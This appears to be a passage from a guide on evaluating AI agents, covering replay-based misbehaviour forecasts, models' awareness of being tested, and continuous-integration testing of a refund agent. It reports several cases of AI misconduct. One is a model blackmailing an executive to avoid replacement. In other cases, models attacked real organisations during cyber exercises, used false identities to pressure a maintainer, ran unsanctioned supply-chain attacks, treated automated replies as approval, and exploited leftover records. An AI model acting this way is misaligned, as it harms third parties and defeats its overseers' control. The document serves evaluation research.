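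*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. The correlation between WildChat rates and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11. So if WildChat gives a rate of 10 per 100,000, the real rate could be 1 or 100. The forecasts can separate common misbehaviour from very rare misbehaviour, but they are too imprecise to show a company whether a rate has doubled.

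WildChat did worst on six behaviours connected with agents, such as misreporting tool results and claiming to work in the background, where Sheahan and Carroll put the errors at about 37 times those for the other categories. The 37-fold figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all eight kinds of misalignment, which include these six, so a few very large errors probably dominate it. It is still believable that WildChat does worse on these behaviours, because two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used have no more than two user messages, and people in 2023 rarely asked a chatbot to carry out long tasks with tools.

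Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment only from 3.6 to 4.0. The error rose much more for concealed uncertainty, where the grader has to know that the model had doubts it didn't mention.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models they could compare, their ranking agreed almost perfectly with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios. But nobody checked either ranking against real use of the other companies' models. The judge was an OpenAI model, which Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge might favour OpenAI's models. A second judge produced nearly the same order, but it was also an OpenAI model.

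### Conversations and failures that the method misses

The method tests one reply at a time, so if the refund agent asks a confusing question, the test never includes the customer's mistaken answer. Williams and colleagues say that simulating further turns did not noticeably improve their estimates in early experiments. That may be true for ordinary chat but not for an agent whose early mistakes affect everything it does later.

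The rates are also per reply, so they can understate how likely a frequent user is to encounter a behaviour. If a behaviour occurs in 200 of every 100,000 replies, independently each time, about 2% of ten-reply conversations contain it.

The ChatGPT study also excludes traffic from Codex and from the API, which other companies use to build their own products. A refund agent built on GPT-5.4 would use the API, so its operator can't assume that the ChatGPT rates apply and would need to replay the agent's own conversations.

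Old conversations contain only what people thought to ask the old model. If the company gives the new refund agent the power to close accounts, last month's messages will include few requests to close one, and the old model will never have offered to. More conversations from the same month would not fix this. Even a very large replay can miss the rarest failures, so OpenAI still uses deliberate attacks and targeted tests to look for the ones that would do serious harm.

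Replays also go out of date as people's habits change. When OpenAI used the method for GPT-5.5, it warned in the system card that both the conversations and its own processing of them change over time. Processing may have affected the harassment forecast for GPT-5.4. In that model's system card, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with its harassment policy, or 46.6 violations per 100,000. The more realistic set-up in April lowered the forecast to 36.5, but the real rate was 63.4. If all three figures measure the same thing, the more realistic set-up made this forecast less accurate.

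The study used the same grading prompts before and after release, which makes the two rates comparable but also hides the grader's errors. Suppose a behaviour occurs 40 times per 100,000 in both the simulation and real use, and the grader misses half the cases. It will report 20 per 100,000 in each, and the forecast will look perfect even though the true rate is twice as high.

OpenAI developed the method, chose the behaviours, supplied the graders and tested the results on its own private data. The registered forecasts and published failures make the study more trustworthy than most companies' tests of their own work, but outsiders can't check the rates. No outside group appears to have published a replication since June 2026. Another large developer could repeat the whole procedure with its own conversations. Williams and colleagues also encourage other laboratories to measure how well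 public conversations predict their models' behaviour.

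## Whether models can tell a test from real use

Even a test that accurately imitates real use can mislead, because the model may recognise it as a test and behave differently. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". A single clue, such as an odd file name, may be enough to cause it.

Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate $b_T$ when it thinks it is in a test and at a rate $b_R$ when it thinks the situation is real. If it takes a share $t$ of conversations for tests, its overall rate is $t\,b_T + (1-t)\,b_R$. If $b_T$ and $b_R$ are the same in both settings, the difference between the test result and real use is

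$$r_{\text{test}} - r_{\text{use}} = (t_{\text{test}} - t_{\text{use}})(b_T - b_R)$$

This difference is zero if the model suspects a test equally often in both settings, or if the suspicion doesn't affect its behaviour.

Suppose the refund agent has to ask for a photograph of broken goods, but skips this step in 10% of the conversations it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, it will skip the photograph in 0.1% of tests and 9.5% of real conversations.

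### Three measures on GPT-5.2

A model may be able to identify a test when asked, but never raise the question itself. It may also say it suspects a test and carry on as before, or change its behaviour without saying anything. Williams and colleagues, who ran the replays of ChatGPT conversations described in the previous section, measured the first two possibilities separately, along with a related habit.

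To measure detection, researchers gave a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 the full record of a run by GPT-5.2 and asked whether it came from real use or an evaluation. To measure stated awareness, they had another copy search the model's written reasoning for remarks that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The third measure was "metagaming", which OpenAI describes as reasoning about how the model will be graded or rewarded.

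| Runs by GPT-5.2 | Identified as a test when asked | Stated awareness | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |
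| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

Scheming means secretly working against the developer's wishes, and reward hacking means earning a good score in a way the task's author didn't intend.

The reward-hacking tests show why a developer shouldn't assume a test looked real because the model didn't mention being tested. GPT-5.2 mentioned being in an alignment test in only 1.2% of these runs, but when asked, it identified every one of them as a test. The detection figures could instead overstate what the model noticed. They show that the record contained enough clues to identify a test, but not that the model noticed them while it was working. The detector also saw the finished run and only had to classify it.

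A model's ability to recognise a test matters more for some tests than for others. An AIME problem is obviously a competition question, but a model that tries its best on it will still get a fair score. In a test for scheming, recognising the test could change the behaviour it is supposed to measure.

The detection rate for replayed conversations is close to the rate for real ones. In the refund example, a test that the agent recognised 5.12% of the time would find the photograph missing in 9.49% of conversations, compared with 9.46% in real use. Stated awareness differed more in relative terms, but Williams and colleagues counted it in only about 21 replayed replies and 54 real ones, out of roughly 300,000 each.

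GPT-5.2 replayed its own conversations in this comparison. A forecast for a new model uses conversations with an older one, and the new model might detect that the earlier replies don't sound like its own. The table's figures don't cover that case.

### What gives a test away

The detector's reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`. Its false alarms had similar causes, as many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

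A developer can easily rename a file that gives away a test, but an agent with tools can find other clues. In April 2026, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, identified one of the human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. A refund agent might similarly notice that every order in a test database dates from the same afternoon.

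According to a summary on the website Nexairi Mentis, an AISI case study from April 2026 found that the models it tested could not reliably distinguish its scenarios from real deployment. This is consistent with the rates near 100% in the table, because OpenAI's set included exam questions and standard coding benchmarks, which don't look much like ordinary use.

### Does the belief change the behaviour?

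*Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025) reports an early and widely quoted comparison. Claude Opus 4, now an old model, handled email for an invented company and could blackmail an executive who planned to replace it. Anthropic told the model to consider first whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test.

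These figures don't prove that the belief caused the difference, because the runs were grouped by what the model itself said. Suppose that in half of the runs the model reads the emails carefully, says "test" 80% of the time and blackmails 10% of the time. In the other half it reads hastily, says "test" 20% of the time and blackmails 60% of the time. Even if the stated belief has no effect, the blackmail rate will be 50% in the "real" runs and 20% in the "test" runs. The model might also lean towards a decision first and then describe the situation in a way that fits.

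To rule this out, researchers have to control whether the model believes it is being evaluated. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) did this with a model organism, which is a model built to have a particular trait so that researchers can study it. This one produces a recognisable marker in its output when it takes a scenario for an evaluation. Telling the model in the prompt that the scenario was an evaluation made the marker more common on every dataset. Telling it that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the rate close to zero.

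Telling the model it was in deployment had a much weaker effect than telling it that it was not in an evaluation. According to the paper, this is because a developer can also evaluate a model in deployment, so the model may still give more weight to test-like details in the prompt. A tester who adds "this is a live system" to a prompt may therefore change the model's belief less than intended.

The experiment shows that a prompt can control a behaviour that researchers have linked to evaluation awareness, but it can't show how strong that link is in an ordinary model. The added sentence may also do more than change the model's belief about whether it is being tested, since a model could read "this is not an evaluation" as a hint about what the tester wants.

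Researchers can also leave the prompt alone and alter the model's internal activity, a method called activation steering. They compare the activity that test-like and realistic prompts produce, take the difference as a direction $v$, and add it while the model is running:

$$\tilde{h}_\ell = h_\ell + \lambda v$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the model's activity at layer $\ell$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength and sign of the change. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that steering in the test-like direction made models more likely to say they were in a test, though the effect's size varied a lot between them. This links the internal signal to what models say, but not to how well they behave.

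*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues steered another model organism so that it acted more as it would in deployment, even though the prompt still contained a clue that it was in a test.

The same paper explains how such experiments can mislead. The direction $v$ may overlap with the one that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Steering would then make the model both more suspicious and more cautious, even if the suspicion had no effect on the caution. A useful control would increase refusals by the same amount without changing suspicion, to see how much of the effect remains.

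A model's measured awareness of being tested can also rise for reasons unrelated to hiding anything. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering GPT-OSS-20b towards sycophancy, the habit of giving people what they seem to want, raised its measured awareness about as much as steering it towards scheming. A sycophantic model that recognises a test and guesses that the researchers hope to see bad behaviour could behave worse in the test than in real use.

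There is good evidence that a model's belief about whether it is being tested can control its behaviour in models built to show this effect. The evidence is weaker for ordinary models, and $b_T - b_R$ could be positive or negative for them.

### When a test reaches real systems

A model can also mistake real systems for part of a test, and the test can then do damage. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during capture-the-flag exercises, in which models break into an imitation network to find a hidden piece of information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the exercises.

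Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six that had affected real organisations. The models' written reasoning shows three different responses to the evidence that something was real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared its name with the invented target. In all four of its runs, it eventually recognised that the system was real. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It didn't stop in any of them.
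- **Claude Mythos 5** published harmful code that ran on 15 real systems. It had noted early on that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, but then decided that it was in a simulation. One of its reasons was that the computers gave the year as 2026, which was correct.
- **An internal research model** broke into a company's application while assuming that everything it reached was simulated. When it found evidence that the target had no connection to the exercise, it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

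The research model behaved better once it believed the situation was real, the opposite of the pattern in the blackmail runs. That makes sense, since the exercise asks the model to break into an imitation network. Anthropic acknowledges that the three incidents are not a controlled comparison, because they involved different models and tasks. They therefore can't show that newer models generally respond better.

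In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had acted on false information. That explanation relies heavily on the models' written reasoning. Mythos 5 had a task to finish, and concluding that nothing was real allowed it to continue, so its stated belief may have been partly an excuse.

In September, Anthropic published an alignment assessment that also covered a fourth incident, after a wider search found no others as serious. According to the Italian site noze, the assessment contradicts Anthropic's July explanation and finds that the models' reasoning was biased. If so, a model's statement that "this is only a simulation" can't establish whether the model believed it.

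More realistic tests also make it easier for a model to mistake real systems for a test. Anthropic points out that cybersecurity exercises often include realistic details, so a model can't conclude from a realistic target alone that it has left the exercise.

### The 122 runs at AISI

AISI had a similar incident in the same month, but it had given its agents internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models, in which the institute found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. AISI had also switched off the developers' misuse filters.

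Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and the other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. About 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and 1 of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%) went out of bounds. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

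The 21% is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this in a new set of runs. Most of the actions belonged to one long line of activity, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. The usual formulas for a margin of error assume independent runs, which these were not.

AISI says it can't be certain when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world, or how far they thought they were in a fictional test, and calls the picture so far "mixed". *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (Schneier on Security, 2026) notes that, according to AISI's technical report, the models at one point seemed to recognise that they were dealing with the "real GitHub", a code-sharing site. But an agent can know that a website is real and still believe that the exercise allows it to use the site.

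The instructions left some room for that reading. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they couldn't, but didn't explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe the task couldn't be solved within the rules. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because other agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed. The software developer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and disabled filters.

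### The simulated result for GPT-6 Astra

AISI then studied this kind of behaviour in a full simulation, without the internet. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, again with the misuse filters off, and reported the results in September 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, planting harmful code in software that other people install, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. These attacks were outside the scope of the task, and Astra still carried them out occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit.

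It's tempting to compare the 29.2% with the 10 out of 122 runs (8.2%) in the live incident, but they measure different things:

| | Live incident | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Seven models combined | GPT-6 Astra alone |
| What counts | Any unsanctioned action on the internet | A completed supply-chain attack |
| Targets | Real people and organisations | Imitations |
| Purpose of the test | To measure hacking ability | To look for unsanctioned attacks |

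The last row probably matters a lot, because a test for a particular failure can put the model in situations that make that failure more likely.

GPT-5.6 Sol was tested in both the live runs and the simulation, but even its results can't show whether simulation makes attacks more common. One of its 35 live runs included unsanctioned actions, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.1% to 15%, even if the runs were independent. That range includes the 6.3% from the simulation, and the two rates count different events.

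AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results. If Astra noticed that the targets were imitations, it may have attacked more freely because no one could get hurt, or held back because it suspected that AISI was watching. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which a real supervisor might have refused, but it received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had reasoned that the reply was probably automated.

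Comparing the three models within the simulation is more informative because the method is the same for all of them. But part of the gap between them could be due to differences in how easily they recognise a simulation. AISI concludes only that it is "possible" that Astra would attempt such an attack outside a simulation.

After its own incident, AISI decided that evaluators should have to justify internet access each time instead of allowing it by default. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* describes a later test of both models on a simulated company network. AISI kept the internet off, but a setup error gave the models more access to the network's internal systems than it had intended.

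## Using the evidence together in continuous integration

Developers may change the refund agent's code several times a day, and they can't replay thousands of customer conversations after each change. Continuous integration (CI) tests run on every code change, so they have to finish within minutes and cost very little. They should produce the same result every time they run on the same code, and a failure should make its cause easy to find. Otherwise developers waste time on false alarms and start to ignore the tests.

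Static checks and replay meet these requirements. A full replay of the six incidents in Chawla and Koul's benchmark takes 3.5 milliseconds and makes no model calls.

### Live model calls on every change

Suppose 100 tests call the model, and each passes 95% of the time when the agent is working properly. If the tests are independent, the chance that they all pass is

$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.006,$$

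or 0.6%, so almost every harmless change would fail. For the whole set to pass 95% of the time, each test would have to pass about 99.95% of the time.

VS Code's *What 50,000 Runs of a 5-Line Eval Taught Us* (2026) describes a test in which the model only has to create a file containing the word "HELLO". All the models passed "most of the time", but even on this trivial task they didn't all take the direct route of a single tool call.

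Rerunning an unreliable test until it passes is common but hides real faults, because an agent that fails 20% of the time will pass at least once in three attempts 99.2% of the time. For customer-facing agents, Anthropic recommends measuring how often every attempt succeeds. An agent with a 75% success rate has a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

Cost is harder to judge. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) considers a suite of 50 scenarios with 100 runs each, which would cost 25,000 to 75,000 dollars per check at 5 to 15 dollars a run. However, the paper's own experiments cost 227 dollars for 7,605 runs, or about 3 cents each, and at that price the same check would cost about 150 dollars. The refund agent's short conversations probably cost closer to 3 cents each, but even 150 dollars is a lot to spend on every small code change.

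### Block's four layers

Block's *Testing Pyramid for AI Agents* describes how the payments company tests an agent it develops. It sorts the tests into four layers by how much uncertainty each layer tolerates.

| Layer | How the tests run | What they check | In CI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic code | Stand-ins return fixed model replies, including errors | Retries, turn limits, tool schemas | Yes |
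| Recorded sessions | The harness receives recorded tool results and model replies | Tool calls, their order and the handling of replies | Yes |
| Benchmarks | The real model attempts each task several times | Share of tasks completed, choice of tools, files produced | No |
| Judgement | A second model grades each answer three times, and the majority decides | Quality of summaries, research and explanations | No |

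If a test in the bottom layer gives varying results, Block knows that its own software is at fault, because no model is involved.

Block says the recorded layer verifies that the agent uses the right tools in the right order. When the model's replies are also recorded, the layer tests only the harness, as Block intends.

Block's matching rule may be too loose for a replay to detect changed instructions. It finds each stored reply by a fingerprint of the input messages, but Block's code passes the system prompt and the list of tools separately.

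Block runs its benchmarks on demand and keeps live model tests out of CI because they are "too expensive, too slow, and too flaky". Somebody therefore has to remember to run the benchmarks. Otherwise, a developer could edit the refund agent's prompt, pass every test in CI and release the change without making any new model calls.

### Anthropic's different advice

Anthropic recommends running automated evaluations on each agent change and model upgrade. An Anthropic training course describes a setup where the tests run in CI on a schedule and whenever someone changes the agent's instruction file, skills or hooks (scripts that run at set points in the agent's work). If a change to a skill lowers the pass rate, someone reviews the change before the team accepts it.

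The two policies are easy to combine. A change to the code that reads dates needs only replay, while a change to anything the model reads also needs live calls. Microsoft's tests for Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, use another compromise. According to Willison, they store the model's answers in a small database, so a test should be able to reuse its old answer if its prompt hasn't changed. A single lucky answer, once stored, could make the model appear to succeed every time.

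Neither Block nor Anthropic supports its policy with figures on how many faults it catches or misses.

Anthropic and Block also differ on whether to check the order of tool calls. Anthropic considers such checks too rigid because agents often find valid routes that the test's author didn't expect. With a live model, it is therefore usually better to check whether the customer received the right refund. In a replay, the model's choices are fixed, so a different order means the code has changed, and Block's check makes sense.

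### Thresholds and sample sizes

Instead of requiring every run to pass, a team can set a threshold for the success rate. Suppose the refund agent has to succeed in at least 90 of 100 independent runs:

| True success rate | Chance of meeting the threshold |
|---|---|
| 95% | 98.9% |
| 90% | 58% |
| 80% | 0.6% |

This rule almost always accepts an agent that works 95% of the time and rejects one that works 80% of the time. But if a change lowers an agent's success rate from 95% to 90%, the agent will still pass more than half the time.

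To compare two versions, the team has to choose how often it will accept a false alarm and how often it wants to detect a real difference. With a two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference), each version needs about

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

runs, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates. For 90% and 80%, this gives 196, or about 200 runs per version. Telling 90% from 85% takes about 680. With 20 runs per version, the team would detect a drop from 90% to 80% only about one time in seven.

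Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures. It argues that this is enough early in development, when a single change often has a large effect, but that a mature agent may need more tasks.

Bhardwaj estimates that about 100 runs are enough to detect a 10-point drop, with a 5% false alarm rate and 90% power. That figure fits a one-sided test against a baseline already known to be 90%. If the team also has to measure the old version, it needs a little over 200 runs of each version for the same false alarm rate and power.

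Bhardwaj also recommends sequential testing, which checks the evidence after every run and stops once it is strong enough. To decide whether the pass rate is 90% or 80%, the test keeps a running total, adding $\log(0.2/0.1) = 0.69$ for each failure and subtracting $\log(0.9/0.8) = 0.12$ for each success. With his error rates, the test reports a regression if the total reaches 2.89 and accepts the agent if it falls to −2.25. Twenty successes in a row are enough to accept the agent and five failures in a row to reject it.

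If the true rate is 90% or 80%, this test takes about 54 runs on average, roughly half the fixed 100. Bhardwaj reports a saving of 78% in his experiments, which is plausible if many of the agents he tested had rates clearly above 90% or below 80%. The "100%" saving he also claims isn't comparable, because it comes from analysing recorded runs without new model calls.

Bhardwaj adds a third verdict, inconclusive, to pass and fail. Suppose the refund agent succeeds in 184 of 200 runs, which gives a 95% interval of 87% to 95%. The agent passes if the company requires 85% and fails if the company requires 96%. If the requirement is 90%, the result is inconclusive, and the team needs more runs or a person has to decide.

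The 200 runs should also cover many tasks, not just the lamp conversation. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends repeating each task as well (its researchers used five runs). Two agents can have the same average even though one fails the same few tasks every time and the other fails unpredictably, which is harder to fix. For results that vary both between tasks and between runs of the same task, NIST, the US standards institute, proposes statistical models that often measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

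Thresholds on rates are wrong for limits that the code enforces. If the refund tool must reject any request above the order's price, one overpayment in 200 tests is a fault.

### A release pipeline for the refund agent

The refund company could arrange its tests like this:

| Stage | Catches | Misses | What starts the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every code change: static checks and replay | An accidentally raised refund limit, a misread decimal comma, the return of a repaired fault | Any change in the model's behaviour | The checks pass and the evening's run begins, or at once if the model's prompt or tools have changed |
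| Every night: simulated tasks with live model calls | More frequent wrong amounts after a prompt edit or model update | Confusing messages that no simulated customer writes | A version meets the success threshold and the company wants to release it |
| Before release: recent real messages with fresh replies | Mistakes that real customers' wording provokes | Customers' reactions to the new replies, requests for new features | Error rates stay within limits set in advance |
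| Limited release: 2% of real conversations | Faults in the real payment service, customers' reactions | Rare failures, seasonal changes | The planned number of conversations passes without a serious fault |
| Full release: monitoring | Rare failures, changes in what customers ask | Errors that neither customers nor graders notice | An incident becomes a new test in the first two stages |

The cheapest tests run first, and a failure at any stage stops the release, which also saves money. Kohl and colleagues test BMW's agents in this "fail-fast" order, from single components up to the whole agent.

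The company needs some tasks in the nightly stage in which the correct action is to refuse a refund. If every simulated customer deserves a refund, an agent that refunds everybody gets a perfect score. Anthropic had a similar problem with web search in Claude and had to test both questions that needed a search and questions that didn't.

Each run should also start from a clean database. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading records left by earlier attempts.

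Some of the nightly checks can compare runs with each other. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) calls this metamorphic testing and lists it among the useful methods for systems whose output varies. For example, the tester can give the same lamp a different order number. The refund should stay the same, so if the amount changes, the tester has found the refund agent's main fault. Rewording the customer's message is another good check, because the Princeton researchers found that agents often cope well with a failed service but can go wrong after a harmless change of wording. They also found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations on τ-bench for every model they studied.

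The team should compare each night's result with the last released version, not with the previous night's result. Otherwise, ten changes that each lower the score by one percentage point could all pass. At a two-sided 5% significance level, chance alone will produce an apparent drop about once every 40 nights, so a person should read some of the failed conversations before blaming the latest change. Problems with the test can also lower the score. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a research benchmark, but 95% after Anthropic fixed errors in the test and gave the model a less restrictive harness.

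Before release, the company should run both the current version and the new one on the same recent messages. The current version's error rate is already known, so its results can be used to check the test set-up.

If the company handles 50,000 conversations a month, a 2% release covers 1,000 of them. If the current version gets 5% of refunds wrong, a month of limited release would reliably reveal a rise to about 7%, but probably not to 5.5%. The company should assign customers to the new version at random and keep the refund tool's price check in place.

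After full release, the company can grade a sample of conversations. hamel.dev's *How are evaluations used differently in CI/CD vs. monitoring production?* (2025) notes that real conversations usually have no correct answer to compare against, unlike the small, carefully chosen sets that suit CI. Little official guidance covers this stage. After three workshops and a literature review, NIST (2026) reported repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring.

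When something does go wrong, Anthropic's course gives the job of writing the new test to the team that was responsible for the incident.

### Changes that make old results invalid

A test result applies to the system that produced it. Kohl and colleagues retest an agent after any change to its components, including its prompt, model, tools and stored documents, but different changes need different tests.

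| Change | What no longer holds | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Success rates, plan scores and forecasts for the old model | Repeat every test that calls the model and re-record ordinary conversations |
| New prompt | The recorded replies to the old prompt, and the success rates | Re-record and repeat the simulated tasks |
| New tool schema, description or output format | Recorded calls and results, and the model's measured choice of tools | Update the recordings, check the schema and repeat the simulated tasks |
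| New permissions | Conclusions about the harm the agent can do | Review every route to the new access, then simulate its misuse |
| Change in an outside service | Recorded and imitated responses from that service | Call its test version, re-record and update the simulator |
| New grader | Comparisons with earlier grades | Grade old and new runs again with the same grader |

Recordings of incidents are still worth keeping after a change of model, because they test the tools.

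The effects of changing a tool are easy to underestimate. VS Code (2026) explains that the model uses each tool's description to decide when to call it. Rewording the description can therefore change the agent's behaviour even if the tool's code stays the same. Output format also matters. Microsoft (2026) found that adding JSON output to a command-line tool raised an agent's configuration score from 72 to 85 out of 85. Switching to JSONL, a very similar format, used 2.6 times as many tokens and gave worse results on every measure.

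New permissions can be dangerous even if every old test still passes, because none of those tests may use the new access.

An agent's behaviour can change without any edit by the company. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that different providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, and that a provider can change its settings. Bhardwaj gives the example of an agent that sorts 93% of support tickets correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after a silent model update. A test that runs only when the code changes would miss this drop, but a nightly test could detect it with 80% power using about 44 runs per version.

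### What each claim needs

A company should choose its evidence to fit the claim it wants to make. The table lists the minimum evidence needed to support some common claims about the refund agent.

| Claim | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|
| No single refund can exceed the price of its order | A review of all code that can reach the payment service, and confirmation that the company runs that code |
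| The repaired tool blocks the refund from the incident | The recorded request, with the repaired tool running live |
| The harness still handles recorded replies correctly | A full replay with checks on the resulting tool calls |
| The model notices when a task needs a missing tool | Repeated planning-only tests with fresh model calls |
| The new prompt reduces wrong amounts on the test tasks | Repeated live model calls with both prompts on the same tasks |
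| The agent handles a payment timeout safely | Repeated simulations in which ordinary code tracks whether the payment went through |
| The new model will probably make more mistakes with real customers | Fresh replies to recent real messages, in a set-up already checked against real use |
| Fewer than 1% of real conversations end in a wrong refund | About 300 randomly chosen real conversations with no wrong refunds, and a reliable way to spot them |
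| The new version caused a rise in complaints | Random assignment of customers to both versions over the same period |

More realistic evidence isn't always stronger. For the limit on refunds, a code review is better evidence than any number of real conversations.

### Reporting a result

Official guidance on reporting is recent and mostly voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft in January 2026 on choosing tests, running them and reporting the results. In response, the Princeton researchers asked NIST to warn that a single run doesn't establish that an agent is reliable.

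The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published guidance in July 2026. It tells testers to keep full logs, to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and all relevant settings, and to report the uncertainty in their results. Tests of agents are outside its scope, but it says that many of its practices also apply to them.

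*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's ISED, recommends that evaluators report the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations and any conflicts of interest. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. A second model that gets 87 right may be no better.

Neither the Network nor ISED has a separate item for stating which parts of a test were recorded, simulated or real. That information is essential for an agent, and a general label can't replace it. For example, NIST (2025) defines "field testing" as human testers using an application in realistic settings, but a reader could easily think the term means use by real customers.

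A short report on the refund agent might read:

> On 2 October 2026, we tested our refund agent (code version 7f3a2c, Model A version 2026-09-14 from Provider B, temperature 1.0) using live model calls, simulated customers and dummy orders. It paid the correct amount in 184 of 200 runs (92%, 95% interval 87–95%), each with a different task. We did not test it with real customers or the real payment service.

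If the 200 runs had come from only 20 tasks, the report would need to include that fact, because the interval would probably be too narrow for conclusions about other tasks. A report on a replay also needs the dates of both the test run and the recording, since a test run this morning may depend on a recording from March.
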